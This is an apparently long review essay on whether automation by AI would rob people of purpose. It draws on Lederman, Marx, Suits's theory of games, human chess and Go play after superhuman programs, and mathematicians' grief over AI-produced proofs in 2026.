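Lederman takes the loss of service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, more seriously than the loss of discovery. He thinks such work clearly makes the worker's life go better. He finds an early defence of it in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Domin, the manager of a robot factory, promises that within ten years there will be so much corn and cloth that poverty will disappear and nobody will have to work. His engineer, Alquist, objects that there was "something good in service and something great in humility".

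Lederman thinks everyone should agree that a world without service would lack something of value. Hardline pessimists also say that humanity would be worse off on balance and that nothing else could make up for the loss.

Karl Marx's 1844 notes on the economist James Mill suggest why someone might believe that. Marx imagines people producing things "as human beings" instead of merely for exchange. If a woman makes a coat for a neighbour who is cold, she sees her own character in it and enjoys knowing that her work has met his need. He comes to think of her as a necessary part of himself, and she is confirmed in his thought and his love. Through all this, Marx says, she realises her true, communal nature. If the neighbour already has a wardrobe full of better machine-made coats, she can still see herself in the one she makes, but he no longer needs it. Lederman concludes that for the Marx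 of these notes, the end of needed work would in a way be the end of humanity.

The philosopher Brian Leiter disputed this in *On dreading the AI future* (2025), a post on his blog, Leiter Reports. He argued that what matters to Marx is activity that people choose for its own sake, so it would be fine if AI made it unnecessary to work for others. For Leiter, the real question is who controls the machines, which could bring about the first humane society in history or just make the rich richer. Lederman replied by quoting Marx's passage about satisfying a human need. Leiter then said that this view plays no significant role in Marx's later work and isn't very plausible.

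Lederman seems to be right about the passage, and Leiter seems to be right that little follows from it. Marx also complained that ordinary exchange does not work like the gift of the coat, because each side treats the other's need as a means of getting something. If he was right, automation would deprive most workers of something they might have had in a better society, rather than something they have now.

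### Whether the loss outweighs the gain

Lederman first responds to the pessimists by pointing out how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, published a post called "Lying Flat is Justice". After failing to find a job that would leave him time for himself, he had cycled to Tibet and back, then settled down to read philosophy and do as he pleased. Overworked young people across China took up the idea. The same year, an American internet forum with the motto "Unemployment for all, not only the rich!" went viral. Danaher agrees, and has written that people should do what they can to hasten the end of human work.

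This is good evidence against jobs but weak evidence against service. A nurse can hate her shifts, her pay and her manager and still be glad that she got a patient through the night. If machines ran the whole hospital, she would escape the parts of the job she hated but also lose the chance to help patients.

Lederman is more persuasive when he calls it narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because you lose the chance to be a hero. Someone who believes that the post-instrumental world is worse on balance has to prefer the present one, even though patients die in it. But the charge applies only to people who are thinking of themselves. The mother might be happy to stop being useful and still be sorry that her daughter will never know what it is like to have someone rely on her. That regret isn't narcissistic, so Lederman also has to show that the daughter would gain more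 than she lost.

Lederman thinks she would. People would still have their families and friends, and they could look at art better than any human has made or climb Olympus Mons on Mars, which is more than twice as tall as Everest. They could take up demanding projects that nobody needs, such as learning a piano piece. He also thinks one real purpose would survive, forming their own character, which no machine can do for them. He is less sure than Bostrom that parents should hand over the care of their children to robots. The needs in ordinary family life are mostly small, and the value of helping each other might outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

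A reader named Jason Polak objected that only sheltered academics could build their lives around self-chosen projects, and that most people need objectives that matter. Lederman answered that academics are often worse at living this way than other people, because they love their jobs.

Like Bostrom, Lederman doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against each other. He says work is far from the most important value in life, and most people would probably agree if they had to choose between their job and their family. But that choice doesn't quite settle the matter, because a person who gives up her job for her family usually still has people who need her.

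Some people also care about what humanity as a whole is doing. *Does meaning require authorship?* suggests that for many people meaning comes from being a cause, and asks whether humans can remain authors of history or will become only its audience. Lederman's worst fear is that they would not even make a good audience. He doesn't consider himself a star in his field, but he understands enough human science and art to feel part of a joint effort. He shares the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He calls this the core of his dread and never really answers it. But he expects people to enjoy the machines' art, which they couldn't do if they understood it as little as cockroaches understand ours.

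### Grief for a way of life

If the pessimists are wrong, Lederman has to explain why he still feels as he does. He found an explanation in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's family lives. Chestnuts were once so important there that the people of one village named a street lined with chestnut trees "bread street". The local dialects have different words for boiled chestnuts, dried ones, and dried ones that are seasoned and boiled. Every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people no longer speak the dialect, and they drive up too fast to name anything. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for this, but he never hears the young wish that more people had to stay, or the old wish to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

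A person can grieve for something and also believe that the world is better without it, because grief is about the particular thing lost, while judging the new life worse requires comparing it as a whole with the old one. Lederman thinks he could reasonably grieve for work that was needed, even in a world that was far better overall than this one. Replying to a reader, he said he had wanted to show that much of the hostility to the best-case future is personal grief, and so to help people concentrate on urgent questions such as who gets the wealth.

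Lederman doesn't expect his children's generation to share the grief. American professionals his age have made their jobs central to who they are, much as people in the valley define themselves by their mountains and trees. Children who never form that attachment will have nothing to grieve for. Women who once did the laundry at the public fountain may miss the gossip, but their grandchildren, who grew up with washing machines, don't.

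This is a good reason to expect that the next generation won't grieve, but it doesn't show that they will have lost nothing, since a child who never hears music won't miss it either. We have better evidence in the valley, where the old people have lived both ways and don't want to go back. Only people who live through the change could make that comparison for needed work, and Lederman tells us to discount their feelings.

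Lederman may also be wrong to blame the culture of his own profession. He contrasts his wife's parents with people like himself, but they spent part of their childhood drying hay by hand with their families, and they knew the hay mattered without having an American attitude to careers. The valley has lost a dialect and many of its customs, but its people still depend on one another's work. Nobody has yet seen a society where people don't, so the comparison with the valley supports his account of grief better than his optimism.

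People who live through the change may not take much comfort in knowing that their grandchildren will be fine. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, criticises the common reply that people who lose their work can turn to family, hobbies or clubs. These may even be better sources of meaning than a job, but a person's history limits which of them she can make her own. Lederman says much the same about himself. His parents saw the purpose of life in answering real needs, and he wouldn't know how to be proud of a life of friendship, art and games, however good it was. The speed of the change could make this harder. His in-laws' generation got used to new machines one at a time over a whole life, whereas AI might bring a century of progress in a few years. The purpose claim is therefore strongest for people who have already built their lives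 around being useful.

### Whether anyone would still have to contribute

Some critics object to a life without work on moral grounds rather than out of worry about meaning. On a New York Times podcast, Bostrom pointed out that young children don't work and seem to have a good life, and that retired people with enough money and perfect health often have a great one. The AI Philosopher, a newsletter, replied that both groups rely on other people's contributions. Adults work so that children can play, and they expect the children to do their part later. Retired people have already done theirs, but on this view everyone in Bostrom's utopia would be a freeloader.

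The comparison is imperfect. A child can look forward to being useful and a retired teacher can look back on it, but a person who spent her whole life in a solved world could do neither. The charge of freeloading is less convincing. The newsletter's model is a college fraternity in which thirty new members cleared tables, washed dishes and cleaned bathrooms every night, and turned on anyone who shirked. They had good reason to, because they had to do whatever he left undone. If a machine did the dishes, a member who stayed in his chair after dinner would make no extra work for anyone, and it is hard to say whom he would be wronging, unless the machine had grounds for complaint.

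Duties of this kind have faded before. Mechanize's *Life after work* notes that farming families often expected children to help from as young as five. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, has an interest in making the end of work look familiar. Still, few parents today would call a five-year-old a freeloader for playing all day. The AI Philosopher could fairly answer that these parents have only postponed the child's duty.

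Contributing has also given people something to bargain with. Uncharted Territories' *AI* treats money as a claim on scarce resources that people get by contributing to the world. It argues that once AI outdoes everyone, society will need some other way to decide who gets what. If people no longer had to contribute but had no secure right to a share, they would be in the dangerous position Kokotajlo described, under rulers who no longer need them.

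The AI Philosopher also suggests that humans may be meant to provide value to others because this makes their souls grow. That would be a reason to want to help, but it can't create a duty to meet needs that nobody has. A man who cooks dinner for a neighbour who has already eaten, and insists that she eat it, does it mostly for himself. He can still owe her things only he can give, such as a visit he promised or an apology for forgetting it, and he would owe her these however capable machines were.

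Until machines meet everyone's needs, the ordinary duty to help remains as strong as ever. Lederman writes that the world is still full of sickness, starvation and violence. A nurse who stayed home today because a robot might one day do her job would leave her patients to the other nurses.

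## Games as an answer, tested on chess and Go

If machines met everyone's needs, the nurse could stay at home with a clear conscience, but she would still have to find something to do. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought people in her position would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defended the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants work and has nothing to eat in winter. Suits's Grasshopper argues that a life of playing games is the best there could be. The artificial purposes in Bostrom's solved world come from the same idea. Chess and Go players have lived for years with machines that outplay them, so their experience offers some evidence on whether games can give people a purpose in such a world.

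### What a game is

As with Bostrom's golfers, a game in Suits's sense needs unnecessary obstacles that the players choose to face. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, he observes that putting pointless obstacles in one's own way would be irrational anywhere else, but seems to be essential in games. His full definition has four parts. Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, apply it to chess roughly as follows:

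1. *A goal that people could describe and reach without playing.* In chess, this is a board on which the pieces stand in checkmate.
2. *Limited means of reaching it.* Pawns only go forward, for example, and a king moves one square at a time.
3. *Rules that forbid quicker means.* A player may not simply pick up the pieces and put them where she wants them.
4. *An attitude.* The player accepts the rules because she couldn't play chess without them.

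The attitude matters because people often use slow methods without playing a game. Thomas Hurka, in *Games and the Good* (2006, with John Tasioulas), describes a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. He isn't playing a game, since he would much rather have the machine. A farmer who owned a machine but harvested by hand because he enjoyed the challenge would be playing one.

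Carlson and Bolt explain in *Grasshopper Theology* that a cheat isn't playing the game. A chess player who copies her moves from a hidden phone can reach checkmate, but she hasn't won, because nobody can win a game without playing it. If Suits is right, a program stronger than the world champion doesn't spoil chess, just as helicopters don't spoil mountaineering.

### Why only games would be left

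Suits's Utopia is a post-instrumental world in which machines read people's minds and instantly supply whatever they want, so people do only what they value for its own sake. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* retells his example of a carpenter who could have a house at once but builds one by hand anyway. Everybody already has a house, so his is about as useful as a ball going through a hoop. He chooses the slower means because he loves carpentry, and that makes it a game. A scientist who works out by experiment what the machines could tell him is also playing a game, like someone who does a crossword without looking at the solution.

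Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), John Danaher's blog, uses the term *games by default* for activities such as building and research, which are not games now but would become games once machines made them unnecessary. Chess is a *game by design*, because checkmate never served a practical need. A life of games might therefore be less strange than it sounds, because people could keep doing much of what they do today without the consequences.

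Suits went further. According to Erspamer and Ridge, he expected art, love and friendship to vanish along with scarcity, and thought only games could keep "enough effort in Utopia to make life worth living". This is hard to believe. The girl wants her own mother to read to her, and no quicker method could satisfy that wish, so her mother isn't playing a game when she reads. Suits can avoid such cases only by supposing that nobody in Utopia has such wishes.

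It is also unclear why games should be better than the other things people do for pleasure. Carlson and Bolt quote the sport philosopher Doug McLaughlin, who asks why anyone in Utopia would choose football over reading a good book. Another sport philosopher, Deb Vossen, suggests that newcomers would travel, sunbathe and play the trombone until they tired of it, then turn to games, which stay interesting for longer. That may be true of sunbathing, but people reread novels and visit the same friends for decades.

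Erspamer and Ridge found a problem in Suits's definition of a game. Suits didn't want to count a man with a free afternoon who strolls home the long way as playing a game, so he defined inefficiency as using more than necessary of some *limited* resource. But nothing is limited in his Utopia, so nobody there can be inefficient, and so nobody can play a game. Suits later wrote that games create their own scarcity, as poker does by allowing only fifty-two cards. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this doesn't help. A telepathic machine could still put any number of golf balls into holes without using up any limited resource. And the rules don't forbid any more efficient way of *winning* at golf, because anyone who breaks them hasn't won.

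They suggest leaving out efficiency and saying instead that players accept the rules for the sake of the difficulty, a repair Hurka had proposed in 2019. A hole-in-one with a club is still hard in a world where machines can move golf balls by magic. The repair seems to require little change to Suits's account, since his carpenter already prefers carpentry for its skill.

Suits's own worry was about how people would feel. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes the Grasshopper's vision of people who believe that life is worthless unless they are doing something useful. When they realise that all their striving is only a game, they disappear, "as though they had never been". Otherwise, they deceive themselves into thinking their work is still necessary. Vossen hopes to avoid both outcomes by making games serve a further goal, the absorbed state athletes call being in the zone.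 But a machine that grants every wish could presumably supply that state directly, just as a pill could make the redundant teacher feel needed. The carpenter is a better reply to Suits's worry, because he knows that nobody needs the house and enjoys himself anyway. It is unclear how many people are like him.

### Whether difficulty is worth anything

Nobody has a use for the carpenter's house, so any value in his work has to come from the activity itself. Aristotle held that when an activity aims at a product, the product is better than the activity. On this view, building an unwanted house would be nearly worthless. Hurka disagrees and gives two reasons for thinking difficulty is good in itself.

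Hurka begins with ordinary judgements about achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement, unless a disability makes it hard. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. He thinks difficulty explains most of the difference.

His other reason comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked by stimulating their brains. A woman who used it to experience climbing Everest would feel the thrill, but she wouldn't have climbed anything. Hurka concludes that it is good to be connected to reality, either through knowledge, where a person's beliefs fit the world, or through achievement, where she makes the world fit her aims.

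He thinks an achievement is greater when it depends on many smaller ones, and he offers a simple way to score this. Suppose a chess player reaches checkmate by winning a rook and exposing the enemy king, and each of these takes two smaller manoeuvres. She has then achieved seven goals, each worth one unit plus one more for every goal that served as a means to it. The four manoeuvres are worth 1 each, the two intermediate goals 3 each, and the checkmate 7, which makes 17. Seven unrelated successes, such as winning seven rounds of rock, paper, scissors, are worth only 7. If she fails at the last step, she loses the 7 units for the checkmate and keeps 10. The numbers are only illustrative, but the model explains how reaching a trivial goal can be a considerable achievement. Under this model, a machine also can't reduce the value of her game, because her seven goals are just as hard however well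 the machine plays.

Hurka adds that it is also good to love a good thing for what makes it good. An amateur who plays chess because it is hard therefore has this further good, while a professional who plays only for the money does not.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Hurka himself wonders why people admire weightlifting but not pie-eating contests, and leaves the question open. Tasioulas, who wrote the second half of the paper, thinks that play is the main good in games and achievement is secondary. In a later paper, Hurka discusses another rival view, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's, that much of the value of games is aesthetic and lies in experiencing one's own agency. If either Tasioulas or Nguyen is right, a difficult game may be worth little to someone who has stopped enjoying it.

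Hurka also concedes that Suits's Utopia would involve a real loss. People there could play at medicine by going through all the procedures doctors follow now, but they would never cure anyone. For the same reason, he thinks people should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela, however hard chess may be. He compares what is lost to compassion for real pain, a good that a perfect world couldn't contain. Nobody would bring back pain to have compassion again, and Hurka believes Utopia could still be better on balance than a world that needs doctors. Like Bostrom and Lederman, he doesn't say how he weighs the loss against the gain.

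### Danaher's utopia of games

In *Automation and utopia* (2019), Danaher argues that once machines have met their needs, people could invent and play games and explore virtual worlds more absorbing than any so far. He thinks people should welcome such a world. According to Vector's review, *Automation and Utopia*, he claims that people would remain agents, society would be stable, and different groups could each pursue their own idea of utopia without losing touch with the real world.

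Christopher Yorke, another philosopher, objects that nobody can say what the games would be. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher describes how Yorke excludes one game after another. Boxing injures people, and Diplomacy requires them to lie. Tic-tac-toe is boring once a player knows the best strategy, and Snakes and Ladders involves no skill. Yorke even excludes chess, because people with endless time would exhaust it. Danaher replies that perfect medicine could heal the boxers, that bluffing in Diplomacy isn't lying because nobody expects the truth, and that people bored with one game could move on to another. He also points out that a machine might solve a game in a way no human could follow.

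Yorke is more sympathetic in *Bernard Suits on Capacities* (2018), which takes Suits to mean that good games bring out abilities that ordinary life leaves unused. For example, people could hardly have found out how well they pedal before somebody invented the pedal. This would give the inhabitants of Utopia a reason to design new games and not just repeat their old jobs.

Danaher himself raises a more serious difficulty. He suspects that people can turn almost any want into a need. Once they have food and shelter, they may pursue social status as urgently as they once pursued food. Status is a positional good, so most players will get very little of it. Danaher still thinks that people would be better off playing games than struggling to meet their basic needs. That seems right, but the doctor wants to know whether playing games is as good as curing people.

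### Chess after Deep Blue

If Suits and Hurka are right, a game keeps its full value even when a machine plays it better than people do. Players should have lost interest in such games if people lose their purpose whenever a machine outdoes them, and chess is the longest test of whether they have.

In the second game of their 1997 match, Deep Blue built up an advantage over Kasparov and then allowed him no counterplay. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that he was so surprised that he accused IBM's team of cheating, and kept up the accusation for nearly twenty years. Chess programs have since become so much stronger that an ordinary phone can run one that no human has a realistic chance of beating.

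People kept playing chess after computers became better at it. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* contributed much to the growth, but a game that had lost its point would hardly have attracted so many newcomers. Professional careers survived too. In December 2024, eighteen-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion in a match with a $2.5 million prize fund. Championships between programs draw much smaller audiences, even though the programs play much better chess.

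Professionals have also learned from the machines. According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, researchers extracted strategic concepts from an AI system, and grandmasters could apply them after seeing only a few examples. So people can learn at least some of the concepts behind the machines' play.

The rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, but they can still prepare with one beforehand. Grandmasters now memorise long sequences of opening moves that their computers have checked, and two well-prepared opponents may play for an hour before either has to think of a move. One remedy is to shuffle the pieces behind the pawns, which gives 960 possible starting positions, far too many to prepare in depth. A professional tour for this version of the game, which the former world champion Magnus Carlsen helped to found,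 began in 2025. This remedy fits Suits's account of games, because the players changed the rules to restore an obstacle that they wanted and computers had removed.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go players had less time to get used to the idea. A few years before he played Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, the South Korean champion Lee Sedol called Go "incomparably more subtle and intelligent" than chess, as quoted in *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT*. AlphaGo beat him four games to one in March 2016. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the thirty-seventh of the second game, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

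A stronger version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017. He said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months a newer program, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 89–11. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and says no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would beat it about once in 1,600 games.

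The same paper calls these programs a boon to Go. Lee's defeat brought the game to wide public attention, and amateurs and professionals now use AI in all serious study. The paper's dataset includes 31,559 games that 1,852 people played against one another after AlphaGo's arrival. These games are good evidence that serious competition continued, but they don't show whether more people took up Go than gave it up.

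The evidence that people play better is stronger. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, studied more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice, which required evaluating 58 billion hypothetical positions. The quality of human moves rose significantly after the arrival of superhuman AI. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these became more closely associated with good play.

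*Computers and chess masters* reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' decisions stayed fairly stable until a free program of this kind appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with younger players improving considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues compared professionals with Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the program. The soldiers did not improve significantly, which suggests that the professionals improved because of the AI rather than a general trend.

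These results count against Yorke's fear that people would exhaust a game like this. After thousands of years of play, humans still had a great deal to learn, and they learned some of it in two years. But people can play better without having more purpose, and a move that is new to the human record may be one a player saw a program make rather than one she thought of herself. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as the AI, and suggests that they may be copying it.

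### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee retired in November 2019, at thirty-six. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game, and that people's awe at creativity and originality had largely disappeared since AI arrived.

Lee may have had reasons to quit besides AI. He was in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, and younger players had overtaken him. Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo more heavily and kept playing. Still, Suits's answer ought to work for someone like Lee. He had devoted his life to an activity with no practical use, and AlphaGo had not made it any easier to beat a human opponent.

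On Hurka's account, a win by Lee in 2019 was worth as much as a similar win in 2015. Lee evidently didn't feel that way, and this matters on Tasioulas's view because, if play is the main good in a game, a great player who can no longer enjoy playing has lost most of what the game gave him. Hurka can agree that Lee lost something when he lost his love of the difficulty, but he would have to say that most of the value remained.

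Lee's reasons also resemble Scott's despair at the South Pole. Lee had wanted to be the best at Go, not merely the best human at Go, and until 2016 he didn't have to distinguish between the two. An amateur at a local club has always known that thousands of people could beat her, so an AI that can also beat her changes very little.

### How far the comparison goes

The champions' careers are weaker evidence for games as an answer than they seem, because professional players still provide something that others want and no machine can replace. Spectators want to watch people, with their nerves and rivalries. Most doctors are not in this position, because a patient with a tumour wants it found and doesn't much mind whether a person or a machine finds it.

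Amateurs are a better test because they have no audience, and they suggest that people can happily work hard at something a machine does better. But the third premise of the purpose argument was about being useful. Winning at Go doesn't make anyone useful, so amateurs did not lose what a doctor or teacher would lose if machines took over their patients or pupils.

Work that people once needed and now do for pleasure comes closer. Many people knit, sail, ride horses and grow vegetables, although factories, engines and supermarkets have made all of this unnecessary for them. They already live like Suits's carpenter, and few seem to find these pursuits worthless because they are unnecessary. But it's unclear whether such pursuits could fill a whole life, since most people who do them also have a job or are retired from one, and their families may depend on them for other things. Professional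 Go players do build their lives around a game, and one of the greatest, Lee Sedol, retired, citing AI that he said could not be defeated.

Games have another advantage that other activities may lack. However often programs win, the next two people who play start from the same position, with the result still undecided. A mathematician who wanted to be the one to find out whether a theorem was true loses that chance once a machine proves it.

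## Mathematicians after the AI proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of open problems that mathematicians had been trying to solve, and mathematicians lost the chance to solve them first. Some of the people who had most wanted the answers wept when they got them. No other group has yet come as close to the situation that the purpose claim describes.

### Six months of proofs

In January a high-school student asked Martin Hairer whether mathematics would lose part of its magic once machines solved problems much better than people. Hairer has won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. According to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), he replied that the subject was "quite 'safe'", because he had not seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea.

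On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the model found a way to exceed it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the question as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), a Quanta podcast recorded in July, that within about a week mathematicians had used the solution's ideas to settle an unrelated question.

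On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August. One was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which answered a 1999 question about whether finite structures can approximate every infinite group. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computation to find all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000.

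In September, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, to be solved.

Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. One discovery may come with several proofs or consequences, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed at most of them, but each success took only about three hours of heavy computing on average. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces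 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

The manuscripts included a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a certain function equals zero only in particular places, which would show how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In mid-October Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, guessed that a proof might come in 2050. Alpöge and Claude produced one on 20 November, in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the following day.

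### What the mathematicians lost

Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, found 16 problems from his own area in the October release. The next day he told the radio station France Inter that he had cried and woken his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said, a quote that also appears in Revue21's *Maths et IA* (2026). He had expected a few of the major open problems he had ever mentioned in public to be solved eventually, but he later wrote that all of them had been solved overnight.

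Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) describes his note and many others from Proofs and Prompts, a public forum on AI and mathematics that four mathematicians set up. By mid-October the forum held well over a hundred testimonies, which described more than one kind of loss.

One loss was the chance to be first. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, loves nothing more than solving hard problems before anyone else, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Lederman argued that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as joy or understanding. But Hampshire, who was just starting out in mathematics, wrote in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* that creating something new had long been one of the ways people reached the divine, and that AI was closing it to every later generation. Hampshire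 imagines a novelist who cannot begin a story without a demonic librarian reading her mind, finishing the story in a million ways and picking out the best. She might go on writing, but Hampshire asks why anyone would put her through it. Lederman could answer that she still has the joy of writing. For Hampshire, though, the joy came from adding something that had not existed before, so losing the chance to be first means losing the joy too.

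Other mathematicians missed the work itself. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, and his collaborators were making about one breakthrough a year. He compared this to archaeologists slowly uncovering a magnificent dinosaur skeleton, until a trillion-dollar company dynamited the site, handed over the bones and drove away. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, said she was grieving less for the answer to her favourite problem, in percolation theory, than for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to give it. Alain Valette of the University of Neuchâtel had lost the questions that guided him for 46 years.

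Tao was horrified at how much patient work by students and young researchers the release had destroyed, and said that nobody can unhear a spoiler. But the answer alone spoils little. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true and were no less eager to prove it. The machine's proof takes away the possibility that a mathematician's own work will settle the question. Zaremsky could leave the proof unread and keep working on the problem, much as Suits's scientist does experiments when machines already have the result, but he would still know that the problem had been solved.

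Open problems also hold groups of people together. The mathematician William Thurston recalled that after he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, others left the subject within a couple of years. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field". There was plenty left to understand, but hardly anyone wanted to work on it. Thurston had this effect without a computer, by proving things faster than other people could absorb them, and AI can have the same effect on many fields at once.

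Some mathematicians felt they had received answers without understanding them. Tao appreciated the Riemann proof as progress but said that people had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, and compared the method to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was "super excited" about the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Even Alpöge conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Proofs used to convince people by explaining, because nobody could check an argument without following it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that software such as Lean has separated checking a proof from understanding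 it.

Better AI could reverse this last loss. If Claude explained the Riemann proof in a hundred clear pages, Tao would presumably learn a great deal. A clear explanation would do much less for Zaremsky or Chu, because they miss the search. Their testimony is therefore better evidence for the purpose claim than complaints about unreadable proofs, which concern a remaining shortcoming of AI.

### Jobs, credit and the manner of release

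Much of the distress was about jobs and funding and had little to do with purpose. Tristan Humbert was applying for research posts when the October results came out, and he spent the morning rewriting a research plan that had just become obsolete. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week. Hampshire observed that universities may also pay mathematicians to teach and review papers, but expect good theorems in return. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said on Quanta Magazine's podcast that people were already using AI as a pretext to cut money for graduate students.

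Mathematicians also complained about credit. In August, experts who read OpenAI's ten results found that two of the most exciting used recent ideas from other mathematicians without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, according to Scientific American. The Navier–Stokes proof caused a worse quarrel, in which Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the problem with Alpöge, accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit Alpöge, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. OpenAI denied the allegations about the origins of its proof.

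Mathematicians also resented how OpenAI released the October results. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish promptly, disclose their prompts and computing costs, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI consulted the group and followed some of its advice, but withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Daily Maverick describes near-unanimous anger at a release that seemed casual and triumphant.

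These are serious complaints, but a company could answer them with money, proper citations and better manners. Mathematicians who did not have these complaints can help show whether any concern would remain. Duminil-Copin already had the highest honour in his profession and was not competing for a first job. Tsimerman had just won the same medal when he told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would very soon be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do.

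Alpöge is the most telling case because he felt a loss despite having a secure job at Anthropic, his name on the Riemann proof, and control over the announcement. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note in which he called it natural to feel that the proof was an end, and in his own case the "loss of a principal guiding light". He also wrote that what he had seen amazed him so much that he believed it was the dawn of something far greater, so his wonder seems to have outweighed the loss.

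For most of the others, nobody can say how much of the distress was about purpose. Chu's essay of 2 August, written the day after OpenAI's ten results, deals with careers, credit and the power of AI companies, but she is most alarmed by the harm AI may do to human understanding of mathematics. Her October testimony is about years of thinking. Both are sincere, and a person who loses a vocation and a likely salary in the same week has no particular reason to distinguish between the two losses.

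### Whether understanding was always the point

Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that the mourners are grieving the wrong loss. He wrote the essay in the summer, partly in answer to Hampshire. He calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the *residue* of mathematics, and says its *product* is human understanding, which nobody can mass-produce because each person has to rebuild it in their own mind.

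He describes research as a loop. People use their understanding to decide which questions to ask and which definitions to make. Investigating those questions produces proofs, which people turn back into understanding by reading, teaching and arguing about them. Machines have become very good at getting from a question to a proof. If nobody does the rest, proofs pile up and people may even understand less than before.

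Collas distinguishes two parts of discovery. *Priority* is being the first in the world to prove something, and he accepts that machines will make it scarcer. The *journey* is a person's own passage from confusion to understanding, which a machine can't make for her. Researchers have always spent most of their lives learning what others had already discovered, and he doesn't think this ever made their understanding less their own. The physicist Janna Levin described such an experience on Quanta Magazine's podcast. She once had to solve Einstein's equations for a black hole, and she remembers it as a great moment in her life even though the solution was already in the books.

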